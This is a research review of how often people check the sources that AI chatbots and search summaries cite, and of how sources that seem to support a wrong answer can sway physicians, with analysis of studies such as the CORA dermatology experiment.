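### When checking is worth the time

The decision depends on four things: how long it takes to open and read the source, how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much a wrong answer would cost, and how likely the source is to reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile when

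chance of an error × chance that the source reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot says that a museum closes at six and cites a web page. In this invented example, the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking the page would reveal 60% of such errors, and the check takes one minute. If the museum is around the corner, a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes, so it is reasonable to go without checking.

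If the museum is a two-hour drive away, a wrong answer wastes four hours. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 240 = 7.2 minutes, about seven times the time it takes. Checking saves time overall if a wrong answer would waste more than about 33 minutes.

Whether to open the link depends as much on the source as on the stakes. If the chatbot probably copied its answer from the page, checking the page might catch only one error in 20. The break-even point then rises to 400 minutes, so even the long drive doesn't justify opening the link, and phoning the museum would be better.

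Checking can also lead people to reject a correct answer, as people given three passages did about 16% of the time in the CSIRO experiment. Not checking can be sensible for the reader but bad overall, because a mistake may harm someone else. For example, a doctor who doesn't open a source saves a minute but risks the patient's health.

Readers have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the answer itself influences their guess. Citations make it look more trustworthy. Confident wording might do the same, and web search seems to make answers less tentative. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, and analysed the language of the answers but not how readers responded to it. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it. Words expressing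 certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%, so the tone changed less than Huang and colleagues suggest when they say that confident language survived. Still, readers who treat hedges as a cue to check will find fewer of them.

### Hovering, opening, reading and finding

Checking can mean several things, which differ in cost and in what they can reveal.

- **Hovering** over a citation marker takes a second or two and often shows the source's title, site and a snippet. It can expose an obviously irrelevant source.
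- **Opening** the source also shows whether the link works and whether the page is what its title suggests.
- **Reading** the page shows what it is about and how reliable it seems.
- **Finding the relevant sentence** shows whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or never mentions it.

In the museum example, a user who hovers over the citation might see that the page belongs to a different museum with a similar name. But the user can check the opening hours only by reading the line that lists them for the right day of the week.

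Hovering over a source link can be worthwhile even when a full check isn't. Suppose a hover takes two seconds and reveals one error in 20. In the example of the museum round the corner, it saves three seconds on average, one more than it takes. People who hover often and click rarely may therefore be behaving sensibly, as long as they don't treat a plausible title as proof that the source supports the answer.

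Researchers can record hovers and clicks automatically. They can measure reading only roughly, by how long a page stays open, and they usually can't tell whether a user found the relevant sentence. Most of the available figures therefore cover hovers and clicks, although catching an unsupported claim usually depends on finding that sentence.

### Nine conversational systems

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and judge the answers' accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them.

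Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references.

Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" and a risk of over-reliance, though they say this needs further study. The low rates are striking because the students' whole task was to judge accuracy. But one of the questions was why leaves change colour in autumn, and a student who already knows the answer has little reason to open a source. The study doesn't report how often the students accepted wrong answers. With only 12 students, the differences between systems could easily be due to chance.

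### Four layouts for the same sources

Two larger experiments tested whether the layout of the sources changes how people use them. In both, participants questioned a chatbot built on a Perplexity model for at least four turns and wrote a short essay on a disputed policy, such as universal health care. The chatbot displayed its sources in one of four ways:

- a collapsible list, which users had to expand
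- hover cards, which appeared when the cursor was over a marker
- a footer with all the sources at the end of each reply
- a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence that cited it.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, assigned 394 people to one of these layouts or to a chatbot that showed no sources. People hovered over sources an average of 26.7 times with the footer and 24.0 times with the sidebar, compared with 3.8 times with the collapsible list and 5.2 with hover cards. Clicks were rare in every layout, averaging between 0.32 per person with hover cards and 0.85 with the collapsible list, and most people never clicked.

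In the follow-up, He and Liu (*Seeing to Think?*, 2026) gave 372 new participants a stronger reason to open sources by requiring them to cite at least four different ones in their essays. Participants first watched a video on how to open and check sources. The table gives averages per person.

| Layout | Hovers over source cards | Visits to sources | Total seconds on sources | Citations in the essay |
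|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Hover cards | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |

For the two layouts with figures from both experiments, people opened sources about four to five times as often in the second experiment as in the first. The citation requirement and the video probably explain much of the increase, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

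People cited many sources they had not opened. Participants with hover cards each had to cite at least four different sources but visited sources only 1.2 times on average. For sources they didn't open, they relied on the chatbot's summary, and perhaps on the title and snippet in the card.

The visits were also short. They averaged 15 to 20 seconds, which is long enough to find a sentence but not to read an article. He and Liu call each visit a "reading session", but there were almost exactly as many sessions as clicks, so a session means only that someone opened the source.

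The collapsible list probably led to the most visits because it hid the most information. To find out what a marker referred to, users had to expand the list or open the source, whereas a hover card showed the title immediately. More clicks therefore don't necessarily mean more careful checking. Hover counts are similarly hard to interpret, because a cursor can accidentally cross the footer and sidebar cards, which stay on the screen, and people with the other layouts hovered over the markers instead. The gap is much smaller when both cards and markers are counted, with 41 hovers in the sidebar group and 24 in the collapsible group.

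#### Knowledge and agreement

In the first experiment, He and Liu also asked participants before and after the task how much they knew about the topic, how interested they were and how far they agreed with the proposed policy. They report that the footer and sidebar reduced self-rated knowledge gains compared with showing no sources, but that this effect reversed as the number of citations grew. They also report that only the sidebar increased agreement.

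The layouts probably made little difference to how much a typical user felt they had learned. For each layout, the regression has one term for its effect in a conversation with no citations and another for how that effect changes with each extra citation. For perceived learning, the sidebar's terms are −1.93 and +0.08. If the regression uses the raw number of citations, the sidebar's estimated effect reaches zero at about 24 citations and the footer's at about 26. Conversations in the second experiment, which used the same model and topics, averaged about 26 citations.

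The sidebar's estimated effect on agreement also shrinks with each citation, from the headline figure of +1.89 for an empty sidebar to about 0.3 in a typical conversation, a fall of 0.06 per citation. This decline isn't statistically significant, so the true effect in a typical conversation could be larger. Interest is a partial exception, because the sidebar's negative effect on it would shrink but not disappear at 26 citations.

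The regressions also adjust for how often people hovered and clicked. Since the layouts changed both, this adjustment may remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

#### Use of evidence

In the second experiment, GPT-5.1 graded the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when conversations had few citations, and higher when they had many. On the same assumption about the regression, the sidebar's scores overtook the list's at about 18 citations for the overall score and 22 for combining several sources. Hover cards showed a similar pattern for judging the strength of evidence. Trust did not differ significantly between layouts.

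The layouts also affected how often people turned to the sources. When people with the sidebar stopped writing, they looked at sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. After adding a citation, people with the sidebar returned to the sources about half the time. People with hover cards more often went straight back to writing.

He and Liu conclude that a sidebar helps people handle many sources because they don't have to remember where each piece of evidence was. This is plausible, but the experiment randomized only the layouts. The number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they continued, and someone who asks deeper questions may also write a better essay. Neither experiment measured whether people noticed wrong answers, so it is unclear whether a layout that produces better essays also helps people catch errors.

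### Clicks in ordinary searches

People open sources even less often on Google. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

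The 1% figure misses some clicks. Pew Research Center inferred clicks from the next address each person visited, and counted only the first three sources in a summary. It also collected the search results in April, after people had made the searches, and the summaries may have changed by then. On a phone, Google might show no sources until the user tapped for more. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher, but clicking is probably still uncommon.

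Summaries appear more often for questions and long queries, so searches with and without them differ. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data to account for query type and each person's habits. The odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high with a summary as without one. They note that observational data cannot show that the summary caused the difference.

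In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) gave 1,065 people in the United States a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for a randomly chosen group. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. Those who could see the summary clicked on no outside site in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for those who could not. The groups behaved alike on searches that produced no summary. In a later article for ProMarket, the researchers put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

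The two groups rated their search experience about equally, so the people who opened more pages didn't seem to mind. The experiment shows that people see fewer original pages when Google summarises them, which gives them fewer chances to notice an error. But because it controlled only whether people saw summaries, not whether they checked sources, it can't show whether those who saw more pages ended up better informed.

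How often users open sources differs widely between products. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed desktop browsing by US households from October 2024 to July 2025. ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website 5.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for Google queries, and 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside website from it. ChatGPT's rate is lower partly because it answers some questions without searching, so there are no sources to open.

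At the other extreme, *The Washington Post* randomly assigned readers in autumn 2024 to see either an AI answer above its ordinary search results or the ordinary results alone. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the behaviour of 37,561 readers in this test. After about 14% of searches that showed the AI answer, readers next opened an article it cited. The answer reduced clicks on ordinary results by 21 percentage points.

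| Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google summaries (Pew Research Center) | The next page is one of the first three cited sources | 1% of visits |
| ChatGPT at home (Shi and colleagues) | Any outside visit from a session | 5.4% of sessions |
| *Washington Post* search (Lee and colleagues) | The next action is to open a cited article | About 14% of searches |

Laboratory rates are mostly much higher than Google's. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, and Ding and colleagues' participants checked 9.8% of cited answers, where hovering counted as checking. Participants know that researchers are watching and often have no other task to finish. The rates also use different units, so the ratio between them means little.

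But the *Washington Post* rate is as high as the laboratory rates, which suggests that people's purpose matters at least as much as the setting. Visitors to a newspaper's website probably came to read articles, whereas someone who asks Google how many ounces are in a pound doesn't need another page.

Click rates in the field don't measure checking, because people also click for reasons other than doubt. Lee and colleagues note that those who don't click may be satisfied or may have given up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "good abandonment" for a search that gives people what they need without a click.

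People can also check an answer without clicking a citation, for instance by searching again. At *The Washington Post*, follow-up searches without an article click rose by 11 percentage points when readers saw AI answers. Some of those readers may have wanted confirmation, and others may have become curious.

### Why people who check differ from people who don't

People's reasons for opening a source may also affect their trust and accuracy, so comparing people who opened one with people who didn't can give a misleading estimate of the effect of checking.

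Imagine 100 people who read the same answer. Twenty already doubt it and rate their trust at 5 out of 10, and the other 80 rate it at 8. Half of the doubters but only 5% of the others open the source, which changes nobody's mind.

Of the 14 people who opened the source, 10 were doubters, compared with 10 of the 86 who didn't. The average ratings were 5.9 for those who opened it and 7.7 for those who didn't. A researcher who saw only the clicks and ratings would find that trust was 1.8 points lower among people who checked, although checking had no effect and doubt caused both the clicks and the low ratings.

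The bias can also make checking look more useful than it is. Careful people may open more sources and think harder about the question, which could explain why Kim and colleagues' participants were right more often when they had opened a link. It can instead hide a real benefit if experts recognise right answers without opening anything while novices open sources they don't understand.

Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age, education or experience. Comparing the same person's checked and unchecked answers controls for stable traits such as carefulness, but the person may have chosen to check the answers that looked wrong. To adjust for that, researchers would have to ask people how much they doubt each answer before letting them open its source, and the question itself might prompt them to check.

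### Assigning people to check

Random assignment solves this problem because whether people check no longer depends on how much they doubt the answer. Researchers could show people a mix of right and wrong answers with links to sources, and for each answer randomly require them either to open the source before deciding whether to accept it or to decide without opening it. Doubters and careful readers would then be about equally common in both conditions. If people rejected more wrong answers after opening the source, but no more right ones, checking would have improved their judgement.

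Such an experiment would show the effect of requiring people to open a source, which differs slightly from the effect of their choosing to open it. Someone who must open a page may close it without reading it. Researchers could partly address this by asking people to mark the sentence that settles the question, which would separate those who found the evidence from those who only opened the page. But people who find the sentence may again be the more careful ones, so the fair comparison is still between everyone assigned to check and everyone assigned not to.

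A gentler design would encourage a random half of the participants to check, perhaps by paying them a few cents for each source they open. Suppose that, when an answer is wrong, 60% of the encouraged group open its source and 44% reject it, compared with 20% and 32% of the others. The encouragement then raised checking by 40 percentage points and rejection by 12. Dividing 12 by 40 gives 0.30, so checking made the people who checked only because of the encouragement an estimated 30 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer.

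That estimate assumes that encouragement works only by getting people to open sources. If the payment also makes people suspicious of the answers, they may reject more answers without learning anything from the page. Including correct answers would help reveal this, because people who are merely more suspicious would reject more of those too.

The layouts in *Seeing to Think?* worked a little like such an encouragement. Participants randomly assigned the collapsible list made nearly four times as many visits to sources as those assigned hover cards, yet trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This hints that opening a few more sources has little effect on average trust. The evidence is weak because the layouts also differed in other ways, and because opening a source should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, which an average can hide.

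## When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Reading a source protects people from a wrong answer only if they notice that the source doesn't support it. Some people will open the source, read it carefully and become more convinced of the wrong answer. The best evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues, who recorded, just before physicians made their final decisions, whether they thought the sources supported the system's answer.

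### The CORA experiment

CORA, the system they built, answers questions about skin disease. One language model searches 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook, checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient, and searches again if they aren't, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, receives the ten best passages, picks one of the multiple-choice options and lists the passages it used. It doesn't write an explanation, so physicians saw only an answer and its sources.

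The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions in three steps.

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. CORA's answer and the cited passages appeared, and the physician marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

Chanda and colleagues made physicians rate every passage before continuing, so they couldn't skip the sources as most web users do. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than the source's reputation. No physician learned whether an answer was right.

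Across 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their answers stayed right in 498 decisions and stayed wrong in 105.

No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections could have come from thinking again. The counts suggest that few did. Physicians' first answers were wrong 215 times. They corrected 110 of the 171 answers where CORA was right and none of the 44 where CORA was also wrong. Those 44 cases may have involved the hardest questions, though, and CORA's wrong answers may have kept some physicians from correcting themselves.

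### What the overall rates hide

The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. An answer has perceived support if the physician marked at least one passage as supporting it.

| | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived support | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
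| No perceived support | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The bottom row gives the RAIR and RSR. Overall, physicians followed good advice about two times in three and resisted bad advice equally often, but these rates combine two different patterns. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer, they rarely changed their own, whether CORA was right or wrong. When they saw support, they usually switched to CORA's answer, and gave up 15 of 23 right answers (65%).

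Once a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians followed wrong advice 65% of the time and right advice 77% of the time. Because there were so few cases of wrong advice, this 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points. Physicians may have been unable to tell right advice from wrong at that stage.

The overall RSR also depends on how often wrong answers look supported, which here was 23 times out of 48. If a better search engine found plausible passages for 80% of wrong answers, the RSR would fall from 65% to 46% even if physicians behaved exactly as before in each row of the table.

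The table accounts for only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up. In the other six cases, CORA had chosen the same right answer as the physician, who changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these six changes, which may be slips.

### Why following the sources is usually sensible

A physician who switches because a source seems to support CORA is usually right to do so. Chanda and colleagues report percentages precisely enough to work out the underlying counts for all 736 decisions.

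| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived support | 522 | 46 | 92% |
| No perceived support | 122 | 46 | 73% |

The cases that matter most are those where CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. In those cases, CORA was right in 121 of 144 with perceived support (84%) and 50 of 75 without it (67%). A physician who always switched to CORA's answer when there was perceived support would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. The physicians in the experiment gained 93 and lost 15.

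The physicians could have switched to CORA's answer even in the second group, since it was right two times out of three there as well. Always accepting CORA's answer would have been 87.5% accurate, about five points better than the physicians were. They ignored right advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice 17 times, so the "false reliance" in the study's title is the less frequent of the two errors. Both errors leave the patient with a wrong answer, but the 17 are harder to defend because those patients would have been better off if the physician hadn't consulted CORA.

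Perceived support is a much weaker signal for catching errors. Physicians saw support for 81% of CORA's right answers, but also for half of its wrong ones (46 of 92). A safety check that misses half the errors is still useful, but people usually expect more than that when they say a physician can always check the sources.

### How a source can back a wrong answer

A passage can support an answer in general and still be wrong for the patient. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that when CORA was wrong, "no cited source could have truly supported it".

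*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma arrives at an emergency department with a pulse of 194. A model without access to search recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment for her heart rhythm. But adenosine can severely narrow the airways in people with asthma, and the right drug was verapamil. The same model with search looked up the safety of adenosine in asthma, found the warning and changed its answer.

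Suppose the first model had cited a guideline passage naming adenosine as the first treatment. The passage would be authentic, current and in full agreement with the answer, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. To catch it, a physician would have to check whether the passage applied to the patient.

A passage can also be on the right topic but support a weaker claim than the answer makes. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) calls this "citation laundering" and gives the example of an answer stating that a drug causes a side effect. The cited study found only that the two tend to occur together, and explicitly stated that it could not establish the cause. A hurried reader sees that the source mentions the same drug and side effect and marks it as supportive.

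*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that search patient records, counts a clinical claim as supported only if the cited evidence belongs to the correct patient and hospital visit and fits the time in question. For example, a system might report that a patient's potassium is normal and cite a real laboratory result from her previous admission. The number would match, so a reader could catch the error only by checking the date. If the result belonged to another patient with the same surname, the reader would need to check the full name or record number.

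Finally, a source may support the answer while better evidence against it goes uncited. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots for the primary studies on 20 medical questions and compared the results with Cochrane reviews, in which experts search systematically for all the relevant trials. On average, a single response cited 39.2% of the trials in the matching review, ranging from 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63.1% for GPT-5.5. The chatbots were more likely to cite larger trials, which is a reasonable bias. But a physician who opens every citation still learns nothing from the trials the chatbot left out.

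We don't know which of these problems misled the physicians who used CORA. Nobody independently judged whether the passages supported the answers, so the data don't distinguish physicians who misread a passage from those who correctly read an unsuitable one. Physicians also often disagreed about individual passages. Exam keys are sometimes wrong or out of date, and a physician who followed a current guideline would then be counted as having given up a right answer.

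### Whether perceived support caused the changes

Chanda and colleagues state in their abstract that perceived support "increased adoption of correct advice", which is a causal claim. They are rightly more careful in their discussion, because they didn't assign support at random. Each physician judged whether a passage was supportive after seeing CORA's answer, and whatever influenced that judgement may also have influenced the final decision.

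A physician who already finds CORA's answer convincing may read the passages generously and then switch, in which case the rating reflects the change of mind rather than causing it. Physicians were told to judge support separately, but their ratings seem to have depended partly on whether they agreed with CORA. When CORA was right, they saw support 85% of the time (401 of 473) if they had already chosen the same answer and 71% of the time (121 of 171) if they had chosen a different one. This difference is suggestive but not proof, because easier questions may also have had clearer passages.

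Hard questions may also have produced both the misleading sources and the physicians' low confidence in their first answers. A physician who had guessed would give up the answer easily and be less able to see why a passage didn't apply. The physicians never reported their confidence, so nobody can adjust for this.

An example shows how strong the link would have to be. Suppose that 24 of the 48 correct answers in the right-hand column of the first table were guesses and 24 were firm, and that physicians give up two thirds of their guesses and none of their firm answers, regardless of the sources. Perceived support would then have no effect on whether they give up an answer. To nearly reproduce the experiment's result, physicians would have to perceive support for 21 of the 24 guesses and only 2 of the 24 firm answers. They would then give up 14 of the 23 answers with perceived support and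 2 of the 25 without it.

So weak conviction could explain the whole gap, but only if its correlation with perceived support were implausibly strong. The data across all the questions also count against the simplest version of this explanation. Physicians' first answers were right 75% of the time when they later saw support and 58% of the time when they didn't, so perceived support was more common on easier questions. I think perceived support does change minds, but by less than the raw gap of 57 points.

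The size of that gap is also uncertain because the margins of error account for similarities among one physician's decisions, but not for several physicians seeing the same misleading question. Three physicians answered each of 192 questions, so as few as five misleading questions could account for all 15 of the right answers that physicians gave up after seeing support.

The choice of questions limits the results too. CORA's search model rated the retrieved passages sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions (45.5%), and the experiment used only those, excluding any with more than five cited passages. Physicians therefore saw CORA only on questions where its retrieval had worked well. With weaker passages, they might have dismissed more wrong answers, or they might have seen more passages that were on topic but didn't establish the answer.

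### An experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the answer and the sources separately. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each paired at random with passages that support it, passages that match only its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. Passages supporting the wrong answers could come from superseded guidelines or guidelines for a different group of patients. A panel of specialists would have to check every pairing beforehand.

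A few additions would deal with the other doubts. Physicians could state how sure they are of their first answer, which would show whether sources sway only those who were guessing. Half of them could skip the ratings, since rating a passage may change how people read it. Another group could reconsider their answers without any help.

If apparent support changes minds, physicians who receive wrong advice will keep fewer right answers when passages seem to support the advice than when there are no passages. If weak conviction explains the pattern, the passages will make no difference.

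Such a study would need about 70 physicians, and somewhat more to allow for the similarity between one person's decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 45%, it would need about 95 relevant decisions for each of the four kinds of source. If every physician answers 16 questions, gets wrong advice on half of them and is right at first 70% of the time, each contributes 5.6 relevant decisions, or 1.4 for each kind.

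### Why sources helped in the Theta experiment

Kim and colleagues found that links made people less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers, which seems to contradict the CORA results. The results probably differ because Theta's links mostly led to accurate pages that tended to contradict its errors.

Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, but for a question such as whether two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, few web pages would support the wrong answer. Participants who opened a link beside a wrong answer rated its justification 0.79 points lower than those who didn't (4.08 against 4.87 out of 7). For right answers, the gap was only 0.25 points. Participants chose whether to click, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the larger gap for wrong answers is consistent with the pages exposing the errors.

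CORA's errors came from a model that had the passages in its input, whereas Theta's were planted. A passage that leads a model to the wrong option may well lead a physician to it too. A good model is also least likely to make errors that the passages plainly contradict, so its remaining errors will tend to look supported.

The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues fits this account. Its wrong verdicts were also a model's own mistakes, and passages helped people much less on the claims that the model misjudged, though those claims may have been harder. By contrast, the chatbot users studied by Law and colleagues rejected wrong statements that visibly conflicted with the evidence beside them.

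Sources can therefore reduce over-reliance when they contradict a wrong answer and increase it when they appear to confirm one. The overall effect depends on how often each happens, and for CORA it is unknown. Physicians kept 65% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The sources helped on balance if physicians would have kept 50% without them, but did harm if they would have kept 80%. Finding out would require a comparison group that received the same advice without sources.

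Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make things worse by lending credibility to an answer. Good sources don't guarantee that users will reject a wrong answer either. In their smaller study with ChatGPT, participants checked sources on 30 occasions and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer on four of them.

### Other studies of clinicians

Few other studies record what clinicians decide after seeing an answer with sources. The larger studies examine either clinicians' decisions or answers with sources, but not both.

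*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the decisions of 101 US physicians, who wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with a plain GPT-5.4 chat and two with any tool they liked, including products that cite the medical literature. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the study did not measure the effect of sources.

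As with CORA, the main failing was that physicians often left out appropriate recommendations, here ones that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the ones GPT-5.4 wrote. Only some of the tools that physicians chose for themselves were associated with better plans, and the physicians who chose those tools may have differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations.

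Wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it cites no sources. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Random assignment makes this firmer evidence of harm than the CORA results, but the trial did not test whether a citation would have made the errors more or less persuasive.

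Yan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of sources, but they measured preferences. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases, comparing OpenAI's o3 model with search and other tools on, the same model with them off, and the older GPT-4o. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84%), and in 119 of those the main reason was the guidelines or literature it cited. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, the main reason was misapplied evidence, so they sometimes noticed that a real source didn't fit.

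The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the answer produced with tools first in 49 of the roughly 205 cases where it was wrong (23.9%), which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. That label is doubtful, because one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong. The physicians also only said what they would be willing to adopt, and they had not made a decision of their own that they could then revise.

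Research on commercial products lags well behind their use. OpenEvidence is an assistant that answers clinical questions with citations. Its maker reports that more than 40% of US physicians consult it every day, as quoted in the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not assess whether the citations supported the answers, so their study does not rule out the kind of error that misled CORA's users. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 29 physicians and medical students rated a similar assistant favourably, but the study did not check whether its responses were accurate.

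Two registered studies aim to measure decisions. Montefiore Medical Center plans to compare how internal medicine physicians diagnose and manage cases with OpenEvidence and with GPT-4. The two tools differ in much more than their citations, so a difference in the results would not isolate the effect of sources. *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice* follows medical residents who use OpenEvidence while treating patients. For safety, the residents also consult a standard reference for each question, which gives them a second chance to catch errors that a physician relying on OpenEvidence alone might miss.

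## Explanations that cite similar past cases

Most of the sources discussed so far contain general statements, such as a rule in a clinical guideline, but a retrieved case does not. If a system suggests that a patient's mole is harmless and shows an earlier patient's mole that proved harmless, the reader has to judge whether the earlier result applies to the current patient.

A reader who relies on a past case must accept that it resembles the current one in the ways that matter. Two photographs, for example, may look alike only because of the lighting. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) presents a search tool that ranks past images by a named clinical finding instead of by overall appearance. Its tests include conditions that are easy to confuse on a scan, such as an enlarged pulmonary artery and swollen lymph nodes near the lung.

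The reader must also accept that the past outcome was right. A biopsy can establish whether a mole was cancerous, but a past refund shows only that somebody decided to grant it, perhaps wrongly. Finally, the selection of cases must be fair, because for many dangerous moles a large archive probably contains a harmless one that looks similar.

Users can verify less by opening a past case than by opening a document. The full record can confirm that the earlier patient existed and that the mole was harmless, but the case may still be a poor guide to the new patient.

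### When the top three cases agree

Suppose a system finds the ten moles from past cases that are most similar to a patient's. Biopsies showed that seven were harmless and three were melanomas. The screen shows only the three most similar, which all happen to be harmless.

Three of the ten similar moles were cancer, but a reader would probably conclude that moles like this one are nearly always harmless, and might send the patient home. Everything on the screen is accurate, so checking the three records shown would not reveal the problem.

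This kind of agreement often happens by chance. If similarity rank within the ten cases is unrelated to the outcome, each of the 120 possible sets of three is equally likely to rank highest. All three cases are harmless in 35 of those sets and melanomas in one, so the top three agree 30% of the time. Even if the ten cases were split five and five, the top three would agree one time in six.

A better display would give the count for all ten cases (seven harmless, three melanomas) and put the most similar melanoma beside the most similar harmless mole. It should also show how close each match is. If the top three look almost identical to the patient's mole and the others only loosely resemble it, the top three may deserve more weight than the count.

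Doctors biopsy the moles that worry them, so an archive of biopsied moles will contain a higher proportion of melanomas than a random sample would. The number of melanomas among the retrieved cases therefore doesn't measure the patient's risk.

Some systems are designed so that the cases they cite always agree with their answer. *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) describes three ways to choose cases: report the outcomes of all cases within a fixed distance, take the nearest few whatever their outcome, or take the nearest few with a particular outcome. With the last method, the system in this example could show three agreeing cases for either diagnosis.

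### How a system turns cases into an explanation

Case-based reasoning, which is older than language models, is usually described as four stages: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solution, revise it to fit the new problem, and retain the result for next time. For example, an estate agent valuing a house might reuse the price of the house next door, then revise it by adding something for an extra bedroom. Dodge points out that case-based explanations include only the first two stages, so the reader would see the price of the house next door but not the adjustment.

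*CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) combines case retrieval with a language model to answer questions about Australian law. Each of its 2,084 cases consists of a question, an answer, a supporting extract from a legal document, and the names and identifiers in the extract. The system compares the meaning of a new question with that of the stored questions, extracts and names, and combines the three similarity scores with weights of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The best matches go into the prompt, and the model Mistral-7B writes the answer. The user cannot see how, if at all, the model adapts the retrieved cases to the new question.

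Wiratunga and colleagues tested the system on 32 questions and scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose from 0.897 without cases to 0.914 with three cases. The gain is small, and the measure can miss serious errors, since an answer that gets the result of an appeal backwards may still score high. No lawyer or other user judged the answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers in the cases from real legal documents, so the cases are closer to annotated passages than to past decisions.

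A system can also use past cases to make the decision directly. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that retrieves the 16 past posts most similar to a new post. Each past post has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post is similar enough. The system applies the label with the most votes, and a human reviews the new post if none of the past posts votes.

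If shown to a moderator, the voting cases would reveal what produced the decision, which a language model's explanation rarely does. The system also stores the reasons for past decisions so that auditors can read them. But Lu and colleagues tested its accuracy on collections of posts and did not study how moderators respond to the cases.

### What a language model does with the cases

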